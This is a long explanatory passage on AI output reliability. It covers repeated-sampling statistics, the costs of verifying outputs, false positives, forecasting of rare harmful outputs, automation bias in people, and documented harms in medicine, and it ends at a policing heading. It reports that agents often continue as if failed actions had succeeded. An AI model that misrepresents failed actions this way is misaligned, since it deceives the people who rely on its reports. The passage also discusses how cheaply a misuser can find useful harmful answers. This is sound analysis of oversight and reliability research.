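Both formulas assume that every try has the same chance of success, regardless of how the other tries turned out. The results of Li and colleagues don't fit that assumption. With p at 66.5%, the second formula gives Claude Opus 5 a 0.03% chance of succeeding on all 20 tries, but it did so on nearly half the tasks. The first formula predicts that Qwen would solve almost every task at least once, but it never solved about one in ten.

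The main reason is that some tasks are harder than others. Suppose a model always succeeds on half of its tasks and always fails on the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, and it also solves 50% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries and 50% every time. Milletarì and Kundu therefore calculate pass@k or pass^k for each task and then average the results, because putting the average success rate into the formula generally gives a different answer.

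When success rates vary between problems, using the average rate p causes errors in a predictable direction. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ is then only an upper limit on the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. By the same reasoning, pᵏ is a lower limit on the chance that all k succeed. Uneven difficulty therefore makes retrying less useful, and repeated success more common, than these formulas suggest.

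In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) looked at Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024 that solves problems from a standard mathematics test 27% of the time on average. Its success rates on individual problems imply that it would solve 61% of them at least once in ten tries, compared with 96% if every problem were equally hard. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Switching to another model may not help much, since Gemma-7B mostly gets stuck on the same ones.

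Some newer agents show an extreme version of this pattern. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, gave each agent three tries per task. In one category, GPT-6 Astra's score for succeeding at least once equalled its score for succeeding all three times. This means that it got each task in that category either right every time or wrong every time, so retrying did not help.

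Steps in a chain also depend on one another, since an early mistake can spoil later steps. But an agent may notice a failed step and repeat it. Suppose an agent gets 98% of steps right, notices 90% of its failures and can repeat each failed step once with the same chance of success. Counting retries, its success rate per step rises to 99.76%, and its chance of completing 50 steps rises from 36% to 89%.

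The agents that Li and colleagues tested often lacked this ability. In about 80% of failed attempts, averaged over models, the main visible problem was that the agent didn't recover from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful lookup. The share was 97% for GPT-6 Astra. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked. These labels describe the problem visible in the record of each attempt and don't establish its underlying cause.

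### Reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The tasks were 165 general assistant jobs involving web browsing and files, plus 26 customer-service requests. Twelve measures covered how consistently the agents behaved, how well they handled faults and rephrased instructions, how well they predicted their own failures, and how much damage their mistakes did.

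Over those two years accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on customer service and barely on the general tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones.

Their measure of consistent outcomes gives an agent a score of (2p − 1)² on a task, where p is the share of runs in which it succeeds. The score is 1, or perfectly consistent, if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. This is reasonable if the aim is to separate reliability from ability, and knowing in advance which tasks an agent will fail does help a user. But anyone choosing an agent also needs to know its success rate.

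Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person reviews its work. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if no one checks its work. Review protects against these failures only if the reviewer catches them.

Training can improve consistency without making a model able to solve new problems. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version that received extra training on business tasks. The extra training raised the single-try success rate from about 52% to 61%. With five tries, the two versions no longer differed significantly in how many tasks they solved at least once, and with 20 they were almost indistinguishable. The extra training mostly helped people who get only one try, since someone who could retry and recognise a success would have gained little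 from it.

### What it costs to find a success

A right answer hidden among 49 wrong ones helps only someone who can pick it out. On average it takes 1/p tries to produce one success. If g is the cost of generating an output and v the cost of checking it, each try costs g + v, so the average cost of a recognised success is

(g + v)/p

The table shows the result for a model that is right 2% of the time and costs $0.10 per output.

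| Cost of one check | Average cost of a recognised success |
|---|---|
| nothing | $5 |
| $0.10 | $10 |
| $10 | $505 |
| $1,000 | $50,005 |

Generation costs $5 in every row. If a check costs $1,000, making generation free would save $5 out of about $50,000, while a model that is right 4% of the time would halve the total cost. Cheaper generation matters only when checking is also cheap. Attempts at computer intrusion often belong near the top of the table, where checks cost little, because the target's response shows whether they worked. Laboratory work in biology belongs near the bottom.

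Any penalty for failing also adds to a misuser's costs. With 49 failures for every success, a penalty of $100 per failure adds $4,900 to the cost of each success, however cheap the model and the check are.

### Checks that accept wrong outputs

The formula so far assumes a perfect verifier. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every right output but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 outputs from the 2% model, 20 are right and 980 are wrong. The verifier accepts all 20 right ones and 49 wrong ones, so only 20 of the 69 accepted outputs, or 29%, are right. In general, if the verifier accepts a share f of wrong outputs and misses no right ones, the share of accepted outputs that are right is

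p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

The number of tries doesn't appear in this formula. With 10,000 outputs, the verifier accepts 200 right ones and 490 wrong ones, so the share of accepted outputs that are right is still 29%. After 100 tries, there is an 87% chance that at least one output is right, and the verifier has almost certainly accepted something. But if the user picks an accepted output at random, the chance that it is right is still 29%. Iyengar calls this limit the precision ceiling and derives it for more complicated cases, including several models and problems of unequal difficulty.

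A 5% false-positive rate is low enough for a verifier checking a model that is right half the time, since 95% of the outputs it accepts will be right. The same rate is too high for a model that is right only 2% of the time. For even 90% of that model's accepted outputs to be right, the verifier could accept only about one in 440 wrong outputs.

A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. If it also accepts 5% of wrong outputs, only two or three of the 49 false positives remain, and 89% of the accepted outputs are right. But real verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

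A majority vote among such judges makes matters worse when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right ones. If most judges accept a plausible mistake, it passes the vote, where a single judge would sometimes have rejected it. Iyengar found this effect on the mathematics problems but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Even a poor verifier can save money as a first filter. Suppose a $0.10 check accepts 5% of wrong outputs, and a perfect check costs $1,000. Using the cheap check first leaves about 3.5 outputs per success for the perfect check to test, so a recognised success costs about $3,460, compared with $50,005 using the perfect check alone.

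### More samples, more right answers

Two papers from 2024 shaped most later work on repeated sampling. In the first, *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) generated up to 10,000 answers per problem, using a temperature above zero to vary them. They used five kinds of problem: school mathematics, harder mathematics, formal proofs, programming contests and real bug reports from software projects. Their main measure, coverage (the same as pass@k), is the share of problems for which at least one answer is right.

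Coverage rose steadily with the number of samples. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one try each and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time fixed 43% with one try. With the same supporting software, five tries per bug with DeepSeek fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one try with GPT-4o fixed 24.0% for $39. Existing software tests checked the fixes, so v was close to zero.

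The smallest models had the biggest relative gains. Gemma-2B's coverage of the contest problems rose from 0.02% with one try to 7.1% with 10,000. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have risen to about 86%. Retrying also can't help when the chance of success is zero or close to it. Eight Pythia models solved none of the contest problems in 10,000 tries.

Repeated sampling improved results much less where no automatic check existed. On the harder mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample was right, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick the right answer by majority vote and with a reward model, which is a second model that scores answers. Over the same range, the biggest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%, so even the best method picked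 a right answer for only about two in five problems.

Bay and Yearick explain why taking more votes eventually stops improving accuracy. As samples are added, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, which they estimate takes a few dozen samples. The vote then ends up right only on problems where that answer is right. On the others, extra samples make the wrong answer more likely to win. A large vote therefore has much the same effect as a low temperature.

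The software tests were also flawed. For 11.3% of the bug reports, the tests gave inconsistent results when Brown and colleagues reran them on the same solution. For 35 of the 122 contest problems with known Python solutions, the tests rejected some solutions that the benchmark lists as correct. A verifier that rejects half of the right outputs doubles the average number of attempts needed to get one accepted, but this is less dangerous than accepting wrong outputs, because the user can usually try again.

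### The cost of a false positive

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examined what happens when the verifier accepts wrong answers. It used two sets of short programming exercises, each with a basic set of tests and a much more thorough one. The basic tests served as the verifier, and the thorough tests determined whether the accepted code worked.

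Weaker models produced a higher share of false positives. For some of them, even code that had passed the basic tests was correct less often than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o. No amount of resampling can bring such a model up to GPT-4o's accuracy, because more tries don't make the code that passes the tests more likely to be correct.

Stroebl and colleagues then penalized wrong answers. Each model could make up to K tries at a task and had to submit the first answer that passed. A right answer earned one point, a false positive lost between zero and eight points, and submitting nothing scored zero. The scoring did not count computation. They had 200 samples per task and averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings. When a false positive lost four points, the best K was five or fewer for all four models in the main comparison.

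An extra try can do harm even though it is free and independent of the tries before it, again because tasks vary in difficulty. Models solve the easy tasks within a few tries, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be a false positive.

In the paper's simplified mathematical model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a right answer on each try, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The basic tests accept every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. These figures imply that an answer that passes on the first try is right 84% of the time. That falls to 58% if the first passing answer comes on the second try, and to 42% if it comes on the third.

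With the same figures, it is better not to try at all if false positives do enough harm. The first try produces a right answer that passes the tests 56% of the time and a wrong answer that passes 11% of the time. If a false positive does ten times as much harm as a success does good, the expected result is 0.56 − 10 × 0.11, a net loss of about half the benefit of one success, and later tries are worse. Stroebl and colleagues applied this kind of calculation to their measurements and found that, at the same ratio of harm to benefit, the best number of samples is zero for almost all the models they studied.

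This result depends on the ratio, which Stroebl and colleagues don't claim to know for any real use. They suggest it could be very high for security-critical software. It is close to zero for someone misusing a model who loses nothing when an accepted output is useless, and in that case extra tries never reduce the expected reward. The experiments covered only short programs with human-written tests, and used models that are now old. Today's models would get far more of these exercises right on the first try, which reduces false positives but doesn't change the reasoning for tasks that remain hard.

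*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a later study of mathematical reasoning, supports the explanation and qualifies the advice. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. The more tries a problem had needed before an answer passed, the larger the share of false positives. The model judges underestimated how common false positives were.

Iyengar replaces fixed rules, such as always drawing more samples or always asking more judges, with a small trial on problems with known answers. The trial measures how often the model is right and how often the verifier accepts wrong answers, and a formula then sets the number of samples and checks. Across mathematics, science questions and programming, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible choice. Every fixed rule fell at least 2.5 points short in some setting, so the best number of tries has to be worked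 out for each combination of model, verifier and budget.

### Rare harmful outputs across millions of uses

The formula for the chance of at least one success also applies to failures. If a model gives a harmful output once in a million uses, the chance of at least one harmful output is 63% over a million uses and 99.995% over ten million. To have a 99% chance of none in a million uses, a developer would need to reduce the rate to about one in 100 million.

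Ordinary testing can't establish a rate that low. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no harmful output, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 tests about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 harmful outputs.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, developed a way to estimate such risks from small tests. They start from the fact that queries differ. If query i has a probability pᵢ of producing the harmful output, the chance of at least one across n queries is one minus the product of all the chances of avoiding it:

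1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful output, the total risk is 63%. The total is the same if one query has a 63% chance and a million others are harmless. The developer can fix the problem by blocking that one query, but has no such easy remedy when the risk is spread across all of them. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk can be high even when no individual query is likely to produce the output.

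One forecasting method measures the probability that each test query produces a harmful output, even if the model would almost always refuse. The ten highest probabilities follow a regular pattern as the number of queries grows, so researchers can extend the pattern to predict how likely the riskiest query in a much larger set is to produce a harmful output.

They tested this on Claude models from 2024, using queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and multiple-choice questions about misaligned behaviour such as seeking power. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of the misuse cases. Forecasts of the total risk were less accurate: those based on 1,000 queries were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler statistical method.

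Even with an error that large, a forecast gives a developer something to act on when a test has found nothing. But the query sets in these experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the tests, while popular models handle billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones. People who deliberately look for weaknesses change their queries when one fails, so the forecasts could understate the risk from them.

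The chance of harm depends both on how often a model produces harmful outputs and on whether the user has to identify them. Someone misusing the model can easily spot one useful answer among thousands of refusals, but if it appears among thousands of plausible wrong answers, they have to check each one. Someone relying on the model in good faith can be harmed without any such search. If one medical answer in a million is dangerously wrong, the person who receives it may have no reason to think it differs from the others.

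## Why people leave outputs unchecked

People often have a good reason not to check an output, because checking is worthwhile only when the error rate times the loss avoided exceeds the cost of the check. If a model gets a restaurant's opening hours wrong one time in twenty and a wasted trip costs $10, checking is worth at most 50 cents. A two-minute phone call costs more than that if the caller's time is worth $20 an hour.

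In *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, the consultant John D. Cook places tasks on a graph, with how serious an error would be on one axis and how much work it takes to check the output on the other. Image generation is low on both, because a bad picture rarely hurts anyone and a glance is enough to judge it. Checking computer-generated speech means listening to all of it, which is easy for a short message but tedious for a whole audiobook. Code could be anywhere on the graph. An experienced programmer can fairly easily check code that they could have written themselves, but someone who can't program has no good way to check code for a safety-critical system.

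A mistake in a summary of a 200-page contract could be both expensive and hard to detect. If the summary leaves out a clause, the only sure way to find out is to read the contract, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

Cook's graph leaves out the error rate, which also affects how much checking a task needs. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) describes a course that teaches students to check every reference that a model writes from memory. For facts that a tool such as Elicit extracts from a retrieved paper, students are taught to check only a 25% sample, because such tools make far fewer factual errors.

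### When somebody else bears the loss

People may skip a worthwhile check when they bear only part of the loss from an error. Suppose the error rate is 10%, an error costs 1,000, and a check costs 20 and catches every error. The check avoids an average loss of 100, so it is worth making. But a user who bears a tenth of the loss saves only 10 by spending 20. Even if they know these figures, users will skip the check unless they bear more than a fifth of the loss.

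Finding an error can also make work for the person who finds it. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) mathematically models an employee and an institution with separate interests. In the model, an employee who detects an AI's mistake has to redo the task. If redoing the task costs 50 in the example above, the employee's average cost of checking rises from 20 to 25.

Scientific papers have a similar problem. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author only has to set out an argument clearly once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to check it separately. If two more hours of the author's time would save 30 readers ten minutes each, science as a whole would gain a net three hours, but the author would lose two.

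Employers can shift some of the loss from errors back onto the employees who check outputs. SERVSIG, a network of service researchers, reports that holding employees accountable for outcomes tends to reduce the risk of errors. Holding them accountable for following procedures can instead create a false sense of thoroughness, because employees complete the required steps and assume the AI has handled the rest.

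### A theory of unverified deployment

Catalini and colleagues extend this kind of comparison to a whole economy. In the simplified version of their model, each task has two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

In these expressions, i is the difficulty of automating the task, K is computing power combined with usable knowledge, and w is the wage. t is the time until the outcome shows whether the output was right, which ranges from milliseconds for some programming errors to years for a venture capital investment. S is the experience human experts have built up. Firms automate a task when the first cost is below w, and can afford to verify the result when the second cost is below a fixed budget, B.

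Doubling the amount of computing, K, halves the cost of automating each task but doesn't change the cost of verifying it. As computing grows, firms can therefore automate more tasks whose results they can't afford to check. In the theory, they automate these tasks anyway because other people bear much of the risk.

Verification could even become more expensive. In the model, people gain experience by doing routine work and lose it at a steady rate, so their long-run experience is proportional to how much they practice. If automation halves that practice and no training replaces it, their experience eventually halves and each check costs twice as much at the same wage.

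Some of this follows from how the theory defines its terms. Once a machine can do a check, as when software passes an automatic test, Catalini and colleagues count that check as execution rather than verification. Verification is then by definition the part that needs human judgment, so cheaper computing unsurprisingly doesn't lower its cost. But they allow for tools that make an AI's behaviour easier to inspect, and for simulated practice that rebuilds experience, so they don't regard unverified deployment as inevitable.

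Two other assumptions make unverified work look worse than it may be. The production formula gives it no value, although an unchecked answer that is right 99% of the time is often useful. The budget B also doesn't depend on the error rate, but under the decision rule, the amount worth spending on a check falls as a model improves. Some of the unverified work in this theory therefore doesn't need checking.

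Catalini and colleagues are sceptical of using AI to check AI because both may share the same blind spots. They represent this with a large penalty, whose size they assume rather than measure. Machine checking has become cheap, however. *VeriHarness* (2026) describes a system that compares ten attempts at a long task and selects one, for $1.44 per task with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $3.92 with Claude Opus 4.8. The checker in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), running on GPT-5.6 Sol, made fewer mistakes than its strongest rival and cost 23% less. But *VeriHarness* also found cases in which all ten attempts made the same false claim and the checker upheld it, which gives some support to the worry about shared blind spots.

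According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), verification "has become the expensive step" in mathematics because people can now generate papers much faster than referees can review them.

The theory has attracted attention but apparently no detailed rebuttal. Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, an interview with Catalini, jokes that the paper "fails its titular promise of simplicity" but praises its clarity about the problems of using AI at scale. Two other theories from spring 2026 disagree with parts of it. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that the lasting limit is specifying what is wanted. Even with perfect automatic checking, somebody still has to make the decisions that are new to each task, so human effort grows in proportion to the task's size. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) agrees that agents make work easier to produce without making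 it equally easy to defend. It adds that where checking is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it, the problem should shrink as those tools improve.

### How readily people accept wrong answers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. The report treats this as an example of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them.

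Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured how often people accept a wrong answer. They gave 359 people seven short reasoning puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds could consult ChatGPT, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others, with equal confidence.

Participants with access consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

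These figures don't show that using the chatbot was a mistake. If people behaved the same way whatever the chatbot's accuracy, access to it would improve their results as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), an account of the research by Shaw and Nave's business school, accepts that deferring to AI may be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people. The puzzles also make errors unusually hard to notice, because each wrong answer is the one most people find intuitive.

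An available answer can also stop people from recognising that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The AI nearly always got these questions wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask it for advice. In another, access to AI cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

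The effect persisted when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions the AI would get wrong, so their results don't show how often ordinary users end up worse off. But saying "I don't know" often leads people to look for a better source, and a plausible answer on the screen removes that reason to look.

People also follow wrong suggestions that nobody planted. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 difficult items on which the AI had low confidence. Participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they still answered correctly only 29% of the time, so people who notice an error may not be able to correct it.

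### Pay, explanations and warnings

In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, half of the 450 participants received 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group, and followed slightly more of its right answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. People outside a laboratory often don't get such feedback, since someone who relies on a wrong answer may not find out for months, if ever.

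Money alone had a smaller effect in the film experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for a right answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one. When they reminded participants of these stakes before every question, people with AI access asked the AI for advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and their share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8%. At the same stakes, the share was 41% among people without AI.

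Shaw and Nave found little sign that time pressure makes people skip checks. People with 30 seconds per puzzle followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they received, and people with unlimited time followed 74.6%. The time limit did make people worse at solving puzzles without the chatbot, lowering their accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

Explanations don't reliably stop people from accepting wrong answers, and can make them more likely to do so. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the answer easier than doing the task. A highlighted sentence in a source document may take seconds to check, but a page of fluent reasoning may take as long to check as the problem would take to solve.

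*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information for AI answers: the source document, selected passages from it, and support written by a language model. By design, 70% of the answers were correct. Participants were about equally good at judging the answers with all three, but those who saw the model-written support trusted the AI more and accepted more of its answers.

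*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar trade-off among people checking facts with an AI assistant. Some forms of help raised accuracy most when the assistant was right and lowered it most when the assistant was wrong, so they gave no overall gain. Another form raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right and hardly changed it when the assistant was wrong (64.0%, against 61.5% without help).

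Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance, though *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) notes that this takes more effort. Other prompts meant to encourage reflection can backfire. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged AI-written plans and drafts least accurately when prompted to consider the underlying assumptions, and did better with no prompt. A "what if" prompt worked best, but most differences in over-reliance between groups were not statistically significant.

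General warnings alone seem unlikely to achieve much. The participants in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) knew the purpose of the experiment and still missed some of the errors in chatbots' answers. This is weak evidence about warnings, since the study didn't compare these participants with people who didn't know its purpose.

People may also leave outputs unchecked because their colleagues do. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) found in a computer simulation that making outputs easier to check did not solve over-reliance when people copied colleagues who used AI without checking, but letting them see colleagues check did. The simulation assumes that people copy one another, so it can show the effects of copying but not how strong the tendency is in real workplaces.

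### Whether experts catch more

Experts who do their own kind of work seem to catch more errors than study participants given unfamiliar tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all used experts on realistic tasks. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias.

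That comparison can't show whether knowledge or motivation explains the difference, because the experts usually had both. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they have little reason to examine a suggestion closely.

Experts can also miss a wrong output that looks right. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* describes a study in which 22 professional analysts checked AI-generated data analyses. They first looked at what the tool had done, and considered whether the result made sense only after something looked odd. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts in knowledge graphs, which store facts as networks of linked items, trusted wrong outputs too much when the outputs came with a helpful-looking diagram.

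Mollick, a management professor at Wharton, describes an experiment with consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On one business problem, 84% of them found the right answer without AI, but only 60% to 70% did with it. The researchers had looked for a problem that the AI of the time would get wrong, and had some trouble finding one. The experiment shows how much a bad answer can mislead skilled people, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

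### When accuracy improves and harm grows

If people check less carefully as a model improves, the number of undetected errors can rise. In the earlier example of a million uses, a 2% error rate and a 90% catch rate left 2,000 errors undetected. If a better model has a 1% error rate but its users catch only 60% of the errors, 4,000 go undetected. The expected harm doubles if the average loss per undetected error stays the same.

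This can happen only where people were already checking well. Halving the error rate increases the number of undetected errors only if the share that people miss more than doubles, and in the example it quadruples, from 10% to 40%. If users already miss half of the errors, that share can at most double, so a model with half the error rate can't be worse for them at the same volume of use, and users who never check benefit from every improvement in accuracy.

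Higher volume can also let more harmful errors through, even when reviewers are as careful as before. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals still rise by half.

People are likely to check outputs less carefully as errors become rarer. Suppose an employer pays a worker a bonus for each correct output, and a check costs the worker $1 in effort and catches every error. With an error rate of 2%, checking is worthwhile only if the bonus is at least $50, because the worker would have earned it anyway on 49 outputs in 50. At 1% the bonus has to be $100, and at 0.1% it has to be $1,000. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that under any scheme that depends only on whether outputs are correct, the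 pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as errors become rarer. Random spot checks don't avoid the problem.

Their proof assumes that workers care only about pay and effort, so it leaves out professional pride and the fear of being sued. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who concluded that an organisation might rationally accept occasional failures, or even prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged.

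Yin and colleagues suggest that employers plant errors in the AI's output and pay workers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5% of tasks contain a planted error, a $20 bonus makes a check that costs the worker $1 worthwhile, no matter how good the AI is. This works only if workers can't tell the planted errors from real ones.

Rare errors are also harder to notice, even for people who are trying. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones. When only 10% were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Majority votes of seven students missed even more, because most of the students made the same mistake. In a second experiment, on a medical image-labelling platform, people missed fewer cancerous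 cells when half of the practice images with feedback were cancerous instead of a fifth. Planting errors in an AI's outputs might keep people alert in the same way. But the people in these experiments were classifying cells, not checking an AI's work, and an error rate of 1% or 2% is well below any rate the experiments covered.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* is the closest test of the whole argument, although its AI made predictions rather than generating text. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, only on the candidates' mathematical ability, for which he had real test scores. Some recruiters had no AI, some had one that was right about 75% of the time, and some had one that was right about 85% of the time. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. Recruiters with the more accurate AI followed it more often and spent less time on each application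 than those with the less accurate one, but their decisions were no better.

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) interprets the results as showing that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse AI and 74.4% with the better one. The two AI groups were only one percentage point apart. They differed significantly only on a measure that combined decisions with the recruiters' confidence, and that difference was barely significant. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, and notes that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figures they gave.

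Besides being careless, the recruiters who used the better AI must have overruled its correct advice in at least a tenth of their decisions, since it was wrong about 15% of the time and they were wrong about 26% of the time. Collins concludes that they would have done better to leave the decision to the AI.

The lie-detection study *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found the opposite of what the paradox predicts. People judged 57% of cases correctly with help from a weak model and 76% with help from a model that was about 90% accurate. They would have done even better by trusting the stronger model more.

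No study appears to have observed the full pattern, in which a generative model becomes more accurate, people catch a smaller share of its errors and more errors get through as a result. To detect it, researchers would need to know how many errors a model made and how many its users caught, before and after an upgrade. Organisations rarely have that information, because they have no record of the errors their users missed.

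## Recorded harm from outputs nobody checked

Errors that nobody notices leave no record, so every known case was eventually caught, often after someone had acted on the output. Physical injury ranks first, and the clearest example is a poisoning that put a man in hospital for three weeks. Next is a ban on football supporters in Birmingham, which police justified partly by citing a match that never took place. Courts have dealt with more than 2,000 cases involving invented material, where the harm was mostly lost time, money and reputation. AI agents have acted on real websites by mistake, so far with little effect. Invented software packages rank last because the evidence about them is more of risk than of actual damage.

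This order is based on the worst single result. The court cases would probably rank higher by total harm, since there are so many of them.

### Medicine

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide he had bought online, and used it for three months. He came to hospital convinced that a neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to see and hear things that weren't there. He had bromide poisoning, which was common a century ago, when many sedatives contained bromide, but which doctors now rarely see.

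A web search or a call to a pharmacist would have revealed the danger in a few minutes. The injury is well documented, but ChatGPT's role is less certain because the doctors never saw the man's conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so ChatGPT may have reasonably answered a different question from the one the man meant to ask.

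*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether people who consult chatbots about their health do worse than people who don't, which a single injury can't show. The researchers gave 1,298 people written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used any source they liked.

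On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and they chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. Neither result was better than the control group's. People often left out important details, and the models gave a mix of good and bad suggestions that users couldn't tell apart. The error rate that matters for harm is therefore the combined rate of the person and the model, which for naming a condition was more than twelve times the models' own.

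Nobody in the trial was ill, so it could not record actual harm, and the models date from 2024. The results give no evidence that chatbots led people to worse decisions than their usual sources did, but they undermine the assumption that a model which does well on medical questions will make its users equally accurate.

Doctors also use models to write up consultations. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Careless Whisper* that about 1% of transcriptions by OpenAI's speech transcription model Whisper contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. They classed 38% of these inventions as harmful, for example because they added violence or made up facts about people. The 38% figure is the one people quote most often, and it is easy to misread as a share of all transcriptions. There were about four harmful inventions per 1,000 transcriptions.

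Koenecke and colleagues used "harmful" to describe text that Whisper invented, and did not look for anyone it had injured. The recordings came from research interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a comparison group. Whisper invented text more often when a recording contained long pauses, which are common in aphasia. The rate of invented text in these recordings may not hold for conversations in a doctor's office.

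A doctor who reads the transcript right after the appointment can check it against memory in a minute or two, but later checks need the recording. The Associated Press reported in October 2024 that Nabla, whose Whisper-based tool had transcribed an estimated seven million medical visits, deleted the original audio, citing data safety. Deleting the audio protects patients' privacy, but if an invented symptom gets into the notes, nobody can later prove that the patient never mentioned it.

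### Policing

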